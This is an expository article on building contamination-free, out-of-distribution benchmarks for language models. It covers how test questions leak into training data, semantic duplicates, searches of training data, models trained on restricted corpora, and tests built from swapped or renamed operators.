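# Contamination-free out-of-distribution benchmarks for language models: building tests from novel syntax and unseen problem families

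## Contamination, memorisation and generalisation

A benchmark for language models is a set of questions with a scoring rule. A model may score highly because it has learned a skill that carries over to new problems, or because its training data contained the test questions or material that gives away their solutions, which researchers call contamination. Contamination-free out-of-distribution benchmarks are meant to distinguish these explanations by using questions that the training data should not contain. Designers build these questions from altered or invented formal languages, very rare programming languages, new kinds of puzzle or hand-made games. How well such a benchmark works depends on what is new about its questions and to whom they are new.

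### How test questions reach the training data

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model adjusts its internal weights to predict each next word fragment in an enormous body of text, including web pages and program code. In post-training, developers make this text predictor useful by training it on worked answers to imitate, pairs of answers with the better one labelled, and problems with a reward for a correct solution. Most leading developers do not release the data from either stage. Olmo 3 is an exception, since outsiders can search both its pretraining mix and the separate datasets for each kind of post-training.

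To score sums and logic puzzles, a program compares the model's final answers with the stored ones and reports the share that match. To score code, the evaluator runs it against tests. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) sampled ten programs for each problem, ran them against about 17 tests on average, and reported the fraction that passed every test as the Pass@1 score. Neither method checks how the model got its answer, so a model that recites a memorised solution gets the same mark as one that works it out.

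Test questions can enter at either stage, most simply as verbatim copies, because benchmarks are often posted on the public web, where developers collect data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's data and found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic-grid puzzles, among the problems used for reward-based post-training. The Olmo team had run the usual overlap filters and reported ZebraLogic scores for the model; they have since fixed the error. Training data also contains paraphrased test items, called semantic duplicates, which such filters mostly miss.

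The most diffuse route involves no copying. A developer who expects a model to face logic puzzles can generate thousands of them and train on those. It is not obvious that this counts as contamination, since practising a type of puzzle is not normally considered cheating, but it does change what the score is evidence of. Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow generalisation when it extends to unseen questions from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

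### A ladder of novelty

Sudoku can illustrate almost every degree of newness. In the ordinary puzzle, the solver fills a 9×9 grid so that every row, column and 3×3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. A particular grid is an instance, and Sudoku as a whole, with its one set of rules and one kind of solution method, is a problem family.

| What is new | Sudoku version | What success would show |
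|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A grid that sits in the training data with its solution | Recall, and possibly more |
| The instance | A freshly generated grid | The model has a method that works beyond stored solutions |
| The notation | A fresh grid in nine unfamiliar symbols | The method does not depend on the usual symbols |
| The family | A puzzle whose rules somebody has just invented | The model can work out a method for itself |

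Solving a new Sudoku puzzle requires only a small generalisation from puzzles seen in training, but it rules out pure recall. There are about 6.7 × 10²¹ ways to fill a Sudoku grid, so a freshly generated puzzle is almost certainly absent from any training set. Swapping the nine digits for nine letters leaves the puzzle mathematically identical, since solving it involves no arithmetic. A model that solves the digit version but fails after the swap had tied its method to the digits. Success is weaker evidence than it might seem, because a capable model can translate the letters back into digits and solve the puzzle as before, though it still has to learn the new symbols from the prompt.

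A model can solve many problems of the size it was trained on and still fail on easier, smaller ones. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues, 2026) compares two small neural networks, specialised puzzle solvers rather than language models, trained on 1,000 ordinary 9×9 Sudokus and many altered versions of them. The networks solved 64% and 72% of 422,786 test grids of that size, but neither solved any of 288 much easier 4×4 grids. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, solved every 4×4 grid but only about 22% of the 9×9 ones. Freinschlag and colleagues conclude that the two networks never learned the rules of Sudoku. That seems fair, although training data with only one size of grid can't show which parts of the rules change with size.

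The same experiment shows why "out-of-distribution" (OOD) needs a qualifier, because test data can differ from training data in size, notation, rules or other ways. A 4×4 grid is OOD in size for the two networks. It probably isn't for GPT-OSS-20B, whose pretraining data included Sudoku-like problems; for that model, the 9×9 grid is simply harder. A low score on an unfamiliar test can therefore come from either novelty or difficulty.

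*Sudoku-Bench* (Seely, Imajuku and colleagues, 2025) collects 100 puzzles, most of them variants with extra rules. Setters invented some of these rules, but a puzzle can also be new because it combines familiar ones. In *Ascension*, for example, equal digits cannot be a chess knight's move apart, and the digits along an arrow must add up to the digit in its circle. Both rules are common among enthusiasts, but together they force a chain of increasing digits across an empty grid. Seely and colleagues know of no other puzzle with that opening.

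In May 2025 the best model solved fewer than 15% of the collection, a result that is now out of date. The score also partly reflected difficulty with ordinary Sudoku, because the set included twenty hard puzzles with standard rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the comparison, solved none of the 70 full-sized puzzles, including the ordinary ones. When a model fails ordinary puzzles too, its failures on unfamiliar ones are hard to attribute to novelty.

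### New to the system, new to its developer

Freinschlag and colleagues also built a network designed to treat all symbols alike. After training only on 9×9 grids, it solved 95% of the 4×4 grids, and swapping symbols cannot affect its answers. These results partly reflect the designers' prior knowledge that Sudoku symbols are interchangeable.

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet objected to measuring intelligence by skill at particular tasks, because a developer with unlimited built-in knowledge or training data can give a system any level of skill. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, based on how much skill it reaches across a range of tasks from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. Tasks that are less like that experience earn more credit.

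Chollet's formal version expresses this distance as a ratio of program lengths. The numerator is the amount of code that must be added to the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples before it can handle the test. The denominator is the length of the shortest program that handles the test from scratch. With enough training grids, the shortest program for Sudoku is a general solver, which needs no changes for a new grid, so the ratio is close to zero. The ratio is larger for a puzzle with invented rules. No algorithm can compute these shortest lengths in general, so the ratio clarifies the idea but is not a practical measurement to report.

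He also separated two senses of "new". A situation can be new to the system but foreseen by its developer, or new to both. A hand-written Sudoku solver can solve grids it has never been given because its programmer anticipated all of them. For language models, much of the developer's foresight comes as training data. A company that generates a million practice puzzles of the kind it expects in a test has foreseen the test, even if none of the test's puzzles are among them. The ARC-AGI puzzle tests grew out of this work, and the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which presents the third test, still defines intelligence as efficiency.

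### Fresh questions and dated questions

Contamination became easier to measure when researchers wrote new versions of well-known tests. GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic word problems that OpenAI released in 2021, had become a standard test of elementary mathematical reasoning, and by mid-2024 top models scored above 95% on it. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that they commissioned from human writers and matched to the originals in number of steps and size of answer.

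The new problems closely matched those in GSM8k. Annotators asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Two older models, trained on data from before GSM8k existed, did about equally well on both sets. A sizeable gap between a later model's scores on the two sets therefore suggested that its training had in some way favoured GSM8k.

Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on GSM8k, and the Phi and Mistral families showed gaps at almost every size. The frontier models of the day barely dropped. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems, which it cannot have seen. It had apparently memorised something about GSM8k and also learned to do arithmetic word problems.

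Memorisation and generalisation are a matter of degree. A model can recall a stored answer, put new numbers into a stored template, apply a method that works only for one size of grid, or apply a general method. The same model can do different things on different questions.

The score gaps were only modestly related to signs of leaked text. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the wording of the GSM8k test, since a high probability suggests that the text was in the training data. The rank correlation between this measure and the gap was 0.36. One of the most overfit models assigned the text a rather low probability, and the Llemma models, whose public training data contain a few GSM8k items, showed almost no gap. A developer who gathers similar practice problems, or picks the version of a model with the best GSM8k score, could produce a gap with no test questions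 in the training data.

Writing a matched copy of a benchmark takes a lot of labour, and the copy stops being fresh once it leaks. Jain and colleagues instead built LiveCodeBench from 511 programming contest problems published between May 2023 and May 2024. It records each contest date so that evaluators can score a model only on problems that appeared after its training cut-off, the date at which its training data ends. The 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek base model scored about 60% on LeetCode problems from May 2023 but about 0% on those from September, the month of its release. Its scores on problems from another contest site, AtCoder, stayed fairly level, probably because its training data covered LeetCode much better than AtCoder.

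*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that calling problems "post-cutoff" establishes nothing without naming the model, since a fixed set of problems stops being post-cutoff for later models. Scores can also drop on problems released after a model's cut-off for reasons other than contamination. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) notes that later LiveCodeBench contests are harder, and uses models with cut-offs after the last problem to estimate how much of a drop comes from difficulty.

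The absence of a drop in scores after a model's training cut-off does not prove that a benchmark is uncontaminated either. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a language model rewrote LiveCodeBench problems without changing the underlying solutions, the drop effectively disappeared. The pattern was similar for questions based on research papers in mathematics and physics. Fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts mostly produced a drop, of up to about 5 points. On multi-step questions that a language model wrote from the papers' theorems, eight models scored about 2 points higher, on average, for papers published after their cut-offs. Comparing scores by date seems to detect recall of particular wording, but it can miss other benefits of having trained on the material.

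Even a perfectly enforced cutoff date ensures only that the specific problem is new. A contest problem from last week may belong to a family that has appeared in past papers for decades. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, tested models on mathematics competitions soon after they took place. They found strong signs of contamination in the previous year's AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, where many models scored 10 to 20% above the level that human results on the two years' papers would predict. But a web search for the new problems found that 8 of the 30 from AIME 2025 were already online in similar form, as was 1 of the 30 from HMMT, a less prominent contest.

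These were mostly easier problems and did not affect the overall results. Balunovic and colleagues also argue that competition organisers vet problems for originality, so new problems demand new high-level strategies, unlike old problems with changed numbers. That is a reasonable defence of contests as a source of fresh instances, but the problems do not form new families, since the subjects and question styles recur every year and any developer can prepare a model for them.

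### What a score predicts

People who use a benchmark score to predict how a model will do elsewhere assume that the new setting resembles the test. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this assumption fails when a model is overfit. The model does well during development, when its test data closely resemble its training data, but poorly after deployment, often surprising its developers.

The ARC Prize Foundation argues that keeping a test's exact questions private no longer protects it, because recent models can adapt to tasks that differ somewhat from their training data. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar tasks, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. With enough of these tasks, the training data cover the likely questions so densely that the test requires little or no adaptation.

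This hardly matters when testing whether a model can solve ordinary Sudokus, because fresh grids are the right test and dense practice is a good way to pass it. It matters a great deal when testing what the model will do with a kind of problem that nobody prepared it for. For that case, the Foundation advises making the private questions out-of-distribution from any public examples. Designers who follow this advice need a way to find out what a model's training data contained.

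## Gathering evidence that a task is new to the model

Outsiders cannot search the training data of most leading models, so a designer who calls a task new is usually inferring it from something else. The main kinds of evidence run roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | What the designer does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The designer's word | Invents a task and knows of nothing like it | Anything the designer has not come across |
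| Scarcity proxy | Counts public examples, such as code repositories | Private or machine-generated training data |
| Test without documentation | Asks the model to do the task before explaining it | Ability that a plain request does not bring out |
| String matching | Looks for identical runs of text in training data | Paraphrases, translations and the same problem in another story |
| Embedding search with a judge | Retrieves training texts with similar content and has a model compare them | Duplicates outside the retrieved texts, and the judge's mistakes |
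| Fully known corpus | Trains a model on data that anyone can inspect | How larger models with other training data would behave |

### Evidence without the training data

If an expert designed a task and says it is new, that is some evidence, but experts can overlook similar problems that already exist. The organisers of AIME 2025, for example, set problems that were already online in similar form. Experts also cannot know about practice problems that a model developer has generated privately.

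Dates are firmer evidence, but using them requires knowing when training ended. *KoAGE* (2026), a test of newly coined Korean words, sorts its items into those from before and after the cut-off of each of 21 models. It uses the developer's documented cut-off where one exists and the month of release otherwise. The release month is the more cautious choice, because at worst it discards some words that were new to the model. Documented cut-offs may be inaccurate, since reported and effective cut-offs differ even for modern models, as Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) note in *A Language Model from 1913*.

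For older material, such as a rare programming language, designers fall back on proxies for scarcity, such as GitHub repository counts. These can support the claim that a model has probably trained on far more Python than on some obscure language, but not that the obscure language was absent from its training data. Even small amounts of text can matter. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) restricted a training corpus to elementary-school material and removed even documents with scattered advanced terms, partly because earlier work had found that models can learn facts from sparse occurrences.

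A more direct approach is to ask the model to do the task with no manual or examples, for instance to write a program in a rare language such as FORM. If it succeeds, the language was not new to it. Failure is harder to interpret, because the task may be too difficult even for a model trained on it, or the model may have a partial ability that appears only after a few examples.

### Searching the training data

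When the training data is open, researchers can search it for the test questions. String matching takes the least computation. It flags a training text that shares, for example, a run of 13 words with a test question. Developers use such filters to remove test questions before training, a step called decontamination. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed what the developers of nine models had disclosed about this step. Every method the developers named compares strings, with runs of 10 to 20 units where they gave a length. Only the Gemini 2.5 report mentions filtering by meaning, and it doesn't describe how.

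Spiesberger and colleagues looked for what these filters miss by using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They embedded all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 GB of text altogether. For each test problem, they drew 100 candidates from the closest 0.1% of texts in each of five datasets, either the nearest ones or a random sample. Gemini 3 Flash then judged whether each candidate was a semantic duplicate, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the pairs that Flash had flagged.

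One study found semantic duplicates for 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Published decontamination methods together removed only 10.9% of the confirmed CodeForces pairs and 0.57% of the confirmed MBPP pairs. The most effective single method, the search for shared 50-character strings used for GPT-4, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.27% of the MBPP pairs.

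"Semantic duplicate" is a broad category here. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the problems are worded differently but the same algorithm solves both. One MBPP task asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its match in the training data asks for the largest sum of any contiguous stretch of a list of integers. If every 0 counts as +1 and every 1 as −1, these are the same problem. But someone who has studied the second problem still has to notice this connection to solve the first, and many teachers would call that learning. Near-verbatim restatements make up 15% of the CodeForces pairs and 2% of the MBPP pairs, so the 75.9% is not the share of test questions that leaked.

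On pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, the judge missed 30.4% of the CodeForces cases in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem. Since the search also skipped 99% of the pretraining data, Spiesberger and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds. However, the judge accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. With hundreds of candidates per problem, a few such mistakes could give almost any problem a false match.

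The second judge should have caught many of these. About 40% of the sampled MBPP candidates also counted as duplicates, far more than that error rate could produce. The evidence therefore supports "nearly every MBPP problem" a little better than "every MBPP problem". MBPP includes simple tasks like computing the volume of a sphere, so a large corpus of code very likely contains most of its problems.

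Finding test questions in a model's training data does not by itself show how much they inflated its score. The same search found verbatim ZebraLogic puzzles in the data for reward-based training, the last of Olmo 3's three post-training stages. The model scored 18% on ZebraLogic after the first stage, 28.4% after the second and 32.9% after the third. Spiesberger and colleagues attribute the final rise to training on the test questions, but the score rose more in the second stage, where they found no duplicates in the data.

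The search found no contamination in the fourth benchmark, MuSR, which contains long murder mysteries that a program and a language model generate from a hidden tree of facts. The solver has to name the killer. The closest training texts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 to MuSR's questions, on a scale where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. Manual review found no duplicates of MuSR or similar problems in the post-training data or the pretraining sample.

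This is about the best evidence of novelty that a search can provide, but searching a sample can miss similar texts. If the full pretraining corpus held 100 MuSR-like texts, a random 1% sample would miss all of them about 37% of the time. Finding none in the sample therefore makes it very unlikely that the corpus holds thousands, but it could still hold a few dozen.

### What duplicates do to a score

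Finding duplicates does not show whether they improve a model's accuracy. Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half and trained Olmo 3 on either exact copies or semantic duplicates of one half, with worked answers from Claude Opus 4.5. They tested the model on the original questions from both halves, and on a related benchmark as a control. The table gives the changes in accuracy in percentage points. Ranges cover several ways of making the duplicates.

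| Benchmark and control | Trained on | Trained half | Held-out half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, TrueDetective | Exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| | Semantic duplicates | +19.7 to +21.5 | +20.0 to +21.9 | 0 to +1.5 |
| ZebraLogic, ARC-Challenge | Exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| | Semantic duplicates | −8.9 to +2.3 | −8.5 to −0.1 | −0.8 to +0.6 |
| MBPP, HumanEval | Exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
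| | Semantic duplicates | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

MuSR is the clearest case. Accuracy rose as much on the held-out half as on the half used for training, so the model can't just have memorised answers. Training on the nearest texts that were not duplicates barely changed accuracy. The quality of the worked answers also mattered. In a shorter run, semantic duplicates with answers from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini raised accuracy to about 82%, compared with about 86% with answers from Opus. The model seems to have learned a way of working through this particular kind of murder mystery.

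Calling that shallow generalisation also requires showing that the gain does not extend beyond the benchmark, and the controls for this are weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gets about 24%, so a flat score there may only mean that the test was too hard to show improvement. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, so there was little reason to expect practice on logic grids to help with it. HumanEval, a set of Python problems, is the control that most resembles its target, MBPP, and its score rose by more than MBPP's did.

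A further problem with the ZebraLogic results is that many of the "held-out" puzzles were already in Olmo 3's training data. I put more weight on the finding that duplicates of some questions raise scores on others than on the finding that the benefit does not extend beyond those other questions.

These experiments used many duplicates, so Spiesberger and colleagues also estimated a realistic number. About 40% of the MBPP candidates from the closest 0.1% of texts were duplicates, or about 4 per 10,000 training examples for each test question. They then trained three models on 10,000 ordinary examples after replacing 500 of them with semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 MuSR questions. After ten passes through the data, the models scored higher on held-out MuSR questions than the same models trained without duplicates, by 11.4 points (Olmo-3-7B), 9.9 points (Qwen3-8B) and 11.4 points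 (Qwen3.5-9B).

The Olmo result is the least reliable. There was no difference halfway through training, and part of the final gap arose because the score of the model without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

Calling this rate "natural" is also generous, because it comes from short Python exercises and the experiment applies it to murder mysteries, for which the search had found no natural duplicates. Taken at face value, a rate of 4 in 10,000 for each of MBPP's 257 test tasks would mean that about a tenth of the training data duplicates something in MBPP, unless many examples count for several tasks at once. It is safer to conclude only that if a benchmark has duplicates at this rate, its scores could be inflated by around 10 points. A developer who generates practice mysteries could easily reach that rate.

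### Measuring distance

A search sorts pairs of texts into duplicates and non-duplicates, whereas a designer might prefer a number for how new a whole benchmark is. Garg, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSynth*, propose one based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. They embed the problems of an existing dataset and of a new one, then estimate

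novelty ≈ (d/m) Σ ln(νᵢ/ρᵢ) + ln(n/(m − 1)).

Here n and m are the numbers of old and new problems, and d is the embedding dimension. For each new problem i, νᵢ is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the old problems, and ρᵢ is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other new ones. Garg and colleagues set k to about 4. Novelty is high when the new problems are far from the old ones relative to their distances from each other. With MBPP as the old set, the measure sensibly gives a low score to HumanEval, which is similar, and a high score to the LeetCode problems, which are harder.

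This method measures distance from a dataset that the designer chose, which may not resemble the model's training data. Garg and colleagues state that their work does not directly address contamination-free benchmarks. In one of their examples, their program turns the exercise "sum an array" into a harder one, in which the array may contain nested lists of any depth. But Spiesberger and colleagues print a text from Olmo 3's post-training data that asks for a function to sum all the integers in a nested list, at any level of nesting.

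To know how far a task is from a model's real training data, researchers have to build that data themselves. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, did this for a miniature programming language. Its programs are formulas in one variable, made from the four arithmetic operations and five functions such as sine and square root, with at most six operators. They enumerated these formulas, kept about 7 million unique programs, and placed each one in two spaces, one reflecting the structure of its code and the other the shape of its graph. Small transformers, trained from scratch on a million programs, had to write a program that reproduced 1,000 input–output pairs.

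The share of test programs a model solved depended heavily on how the researchers picked the training programs. A model trained on programs picked for varied behaviour solved 30.5% of test programs picked the same way, but only about 10% of those picked for varied structure or for both. A model trained on programs picked for both solved about 19% of each of the three test sets. When the test set differed from the training set, the programs that models solved were on average closer to a training example than the ones they failed.

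In a second experiment, Voigt and colleagues trained models only on programs from the central region of a space, which held 80% of the programs, and tested them on the outer 20%. When the outer programs were new in behaviour, accuracy stayed at 13.1%. When they were new in structure, it fell from 18.8% to 13.0%, a relative drop of about 30%. Some of that drop may have occurred because the outer programs were harder to write. The models were also tiny and answered without intermediate reasoning, so the percentages are weak evidence about current frontier models. But the experiment does show that two tests can both lie outside the training data and affect accuracy quite differently, depending on what is new about them.

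### Models with restricted training data

The same idea works with natural language if researchers restrict what a model trains on. Li and colleagues filtered educational web pages down to 88 billion tokens (word fragments) suitable for US elementary schools, up to Grade 5. They trained a 5-billion-parameter model, LittleLearner, on the filtered text and an otherwise identical model on unfiltered pages. LittleLearner's answer to a question about Schrödinger's cat was that it is a cat with two faces.

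The filter seems to have worked well. In a check on 6,000 more advanced passages from another source, it let through 2.48%, and only three passages contained concepts that were clearly too advanced.

Larger versions of LittleLearner did better on elementary-school mathematics questions and somewhat better on Grade 6 and 7 questions, which still resemble elementary arithmetic. Size made essentially no difference on Grade 8 questions. Further training with rewards also helped LittleLearner only slightly on questions beyond the elementary range, even when the practice questions included advanced ones, while the unfiltered model gained considerably more. One possible explanation is that the unfiltered model had partial abilities that its earlier scores did not reveal. This is why a model's failure on a test is not reliable evidence that the task is new to it without documentation of its training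 data. The comparison is imperfect because the unfiltered model had also received more advanced worked examples before the reward-based training.

Other groups restrict training data by date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, and a "modern twin" of the same design on web pages. They describe models trained only on old text as contamination-free by construction, and tested whether such models could learn Python, which was created six decades later, from examples in the prompt. Given 100 attempts at each HumanEval problem, the models trained on old text did far worse than those trained on the web. Every correct program they wrote was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. The most interesting was a decoder, which a model wrote by taking a function that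 shifts each letter of a message five places forward and changing a plus sign to a minus.

Keeping later text out was difficult. Old documents can have wrong dates or contain modern introductions and footnotes. An earlier version of talkie could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and New Deal laws, and the 13-billion-parameter version also has some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Post-training can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues used modern Claude models to rate talkie's answers and converse with it, and one version responded in listicles after this process.

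Luo and colleagues took stricter precautions with TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on text from 1700 to 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editorial notes. For post-training, they used only answers whose words came from a period source passage or a short list of function words. To check the cut-off, they measured the probability the model assigned to descriptions of 2,344 historical events. Models trained on historical text assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cut-offs, while the probabilities from the modern Llama-3.1-8B stayed fairly flat. This check can confirm that most later text is missing from the training data, but because it averages over many events, it can fail to detect a particular leak.

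For a Python test, later training matters much more than leaked facts about the 1940s. ricdomolm's model card for *talkie-1930-coder* reports that, after further training on 100,000 recorded sessions of software work, the pre-1931 model fixed 4.48% of a set of real software issues, against 5.75% for its web-trained counterpart. The margins of error overlap, and both scores are low, which leaves little room for a difference to show. Still, a model that began with essentially no text about computers ended up close to one that had trained on the web. Developers can also use far more than 100,000 examples; the first stage of Olmo 3's post-training alone used about 2 million. A task that is absent from the pretraining data can therefore stop being new during post-training, and the public has even less information about the data developers use at that stage.

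### Claims about a closed model

Even when nobody outside the company can inspect a model's training data, a designer can still be confident that freshly generated questions are new to the model. The same is true of questions people wrote after the model's release, as long as the developer has not updated the model under the same name. However, both kinds of question may still belong to a problem family that is not new to the model.

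Searches of the web or of an open corpus give better evidence that a task is already known than that it is new. A match shows that the material was available and that a closed model could well have trained on it. A search that finds nothing gives some evidence about public text but very little about data that developers buy or generate. Spiesberger and colleagues expect closed corpora to contain more semantic duplicates than Olmo 3's corpus does, partly because developers now often rephrase training text on purpose. Their search also did not cover the synthetic practice environments that leading developers use for reward-based training.

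Nobody outside the developer can measure how far a task lies from a closed model's training data, or show that the data contains nothing similar. Benchmark designers can defend a narrower claim of novelty by stating what is new, such as the rules or the notation, where and on what date they searched for similar tasks, and which models were released before the questions existed.

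## Changing the symbols or rules of a known language

Editing a notation that models know well lets a designer state exactly what is new about a task. The prompt explains the edit, and an interpreter modified in the same way produces the correct answers. Models' scores on the same problems in the original notation serve as a baseline, which helps separate the effect of the unfamiliar notation from the difficulty of the problems.

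### Two edits to one program

One edit renames the symbols and keeps the rules, so that a new sign means "add". The other keeps the familiar symbols and changes their meaning, so that "+" means "subtract". Take this program:

```
a = 8;
b = a + 2;
if (b > 5) { b = b * 2; } else { b = b - 1; }
```

Under the usual rules, b becomes 10, which is greater than 5, so the program doubles it to 20. After renaming, the same program might read:

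```
a ¤ 8;
b ¤ a § 2;
qua (b ¶ 5) { b ¤ b † 2; } zo { b ¤ b ‡ 1; }
```

The prompt explains that ¤ stores a value, § adds, and so on. The answer is still 20.

In the other edit, the program's text stays the same, but the prompt swaps the meanings of + and −, * and /, and > and <. The second line now sets b to 8 − 2 = 6. The condition tests whether 6 is less than 5, which is false, so the program runs the final part, where "b - 1" means b plus 1.

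| Version | Correct final b | Final b by habit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 20 |
| New symbols | 20 | None, since the signs have no usual meaning here |
| Familiar symbols, new meanings | 7 | 20 |

A model that applies the swap to the arithmetic but not to the comparison gets 3, so one missed swap makes the answer wrong.

Replacing familiar symbols with new ones removes cues the model could otherwise use. Giving familiar symbols new meanings makes those cues misleading, because the model has seen "+" used for addition in an enormous number of programs and must now follow a few lines of prompt instead. Both changes require the model to read and apply unfamiliar definitions, so if it succeeds with new symbols but fails when old ones change meaning, the likely cause is interference from the meanings it learned in training.

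### Swapped operators under formal rules

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, using a small C-like language with integers, conditionals and loops. Their prompts contain the grammar, a program and a complete set of formal rules for running it. Each rule states when a step applies and what it produces. In the finer-grained version, called small-step semantics, separate rules reduce the two sides of an addition to numbers, add the numbers, and store the result in a variable. In a second version, written in a system called K, each rule does more.

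The KeywordSwap condition swaps + with −, * with /, "less than" with "greater than", "equal" with "not equal", and "and" with "or". KeywordObf replaces the operators and the words for loops and conditionals with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which training text rarely contains. Before the main tests, the models had to match formal rules to plain-English descriptions, with five options each time. Most models scored almost perfectly under every condition, so trouble reading the notation probably doesn't explain the later failures.

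The main task was to predict the values of all variables when a program ends. The table shows the percentage of 162 human-written programs that each model got right, for seven of the eleven models. The first figure in each pair is for K rules and the second for small-step rules.

| Model | No rules given | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 100 / 99 | 97 / 98 | 94 / 100 |
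| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 99 / 100 | 79 / 79 | 94 / 99 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 / 100 | 41 / 63 | 84 / 95 |
| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 / 98 | 71 / 7 | 82 / 86 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 84 | 93 / 95 | 21 / 3 | 72 / 77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, step by step | 75 | 75 / 77 | 3 / 2 | 56 / 48 |
| GPT-4o-mini, step by step | 68 | 78 / 65 | 2 / 3 | 38 / 27 |

Swapping hurt every model in the table except Gemini more than renaming did. Asking Llama to reason step by step raised its score with the usual K rules from 29% to 75%, but its score with swapped operators stayed at 3 or 4%. QwQ solved 71% of the swapped programs with K rules but 7% with small-step rules, although the operators had the same new meanings both times. QwQ can evidently set aside the operators' usual meanings, but whether it does depends on how the rules are written.

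The paper's title therefore describes most of these models well, but not Gemini 2.5 Pro on short programs, where the swap lowered its score by only 1 to 3 points. Thimmaiah and colleagues also used a program generator to produce longer, deeply nested code, with a median of 794 lines compared with 19 for the human-written set. Gemini got 69% of these programs right with the usual meanings, but only 26% (K) or 39% (small-step) after the swap, and just under half with new symbols. None of the eleven models is newer than 2025, so today's best may well do better.

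In one of two other tasks, models had to list the rules that apply when a program runs without changing any variable until its last step. Gemini scored 90% or above on this task under all conditions. In the other, models had to write out a full execution trace with every rule and intermediate state, and only four models got any traces right. Gemini's small-step score was 32% with the usual meanings and 35% with either edit, so the difficulty came from the length of the answer and had little to do with novelty.

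In a follow-up, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) asked models for a much shorter answer. The models had to predict whether a program runs successfully and, if it doesn't, name the rule it breaks. The researchers took 491 valid programs and made five faulty copies of each, with a "break" outside a loop, a "continue" outside a loop, a division by zero, a remainder after division by zero, or an undeclared variable. They tested only open models, with up to 32 billion parameters.

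On the human-written programs, the earlier pattern reversed, with a median drop of 19 percentage points for swapped meanings and 32 points for new symbols. This probably has more to do with the task than with the models. New symbols replace "break" and "continue", and two of the five errors depend on recognising those words. The swap doesn't change those words, the remainder operator or variable declarations, so division by zero is the only error whose symbol changes.

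A model could therefore ignore the swap and still do well. Valid programs and the five kinds of error each make up a sixth of the test, so a model that read every operator as usual and made no other mistakes would score roughly 83%. The score could be slightly lower because reversed comparisons affect which lines run. The best score under the swap was 81%. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B got 71% here with small-step rules, against 3% when it had to predict the values of variables. The follow-up is useful evidence on new symbols, but its swap condition barely tests whether models follow the new meanings.

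### Counterfactual tasks

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) popularized the idea of changing a familiar task's rules. They treated a task as a function from inputs to outputs under a set of background conditions, which they called a world. Ordinary addition, for example, assumes base 10. They kept the general procedure, changed the world, and compared scores. They argued that a model that has learned addition in general should add about as well in base 9.

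*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) gives an example from this task: in base 9, 27 + 62 = 100. Adding in base 10 out of habit gives 89, which isn't a valid base-9 number because base 9 only uses the digits 0 to 8.

Wu and colleagues built eleven such tasks. In one, the model runs or writes programs in "ThonPy", an imaginary language identical to Python except that it numbers list positions from 1 instead of 0. In another, the model judges whether a chess opening is legal after the knights and bishops have traded starting squares. Each task has a simple comprehension check, such as asking which number comes after a given number in base 9, to catch models that overlook the changed condition.

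GPT-4 and three other models of the time beat chance on most of the altered tasks but did consistently worse than on the originals. Wu and colleagues did not claim that the altered conditions were absent from training data. People use base 8 and base 16 in computing, and the programming languages R and MATLAB index from 1. Because the experiment compares common conditions with less common ones, its results are evidence of uneven skill. They can't show how a model handles a rule that was absent from its training data.

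*Executable Counterfactuals* points out another limit. The prompt states the new base, so the model only has to follow an instruction and doesn't have to infer a hidden fact.

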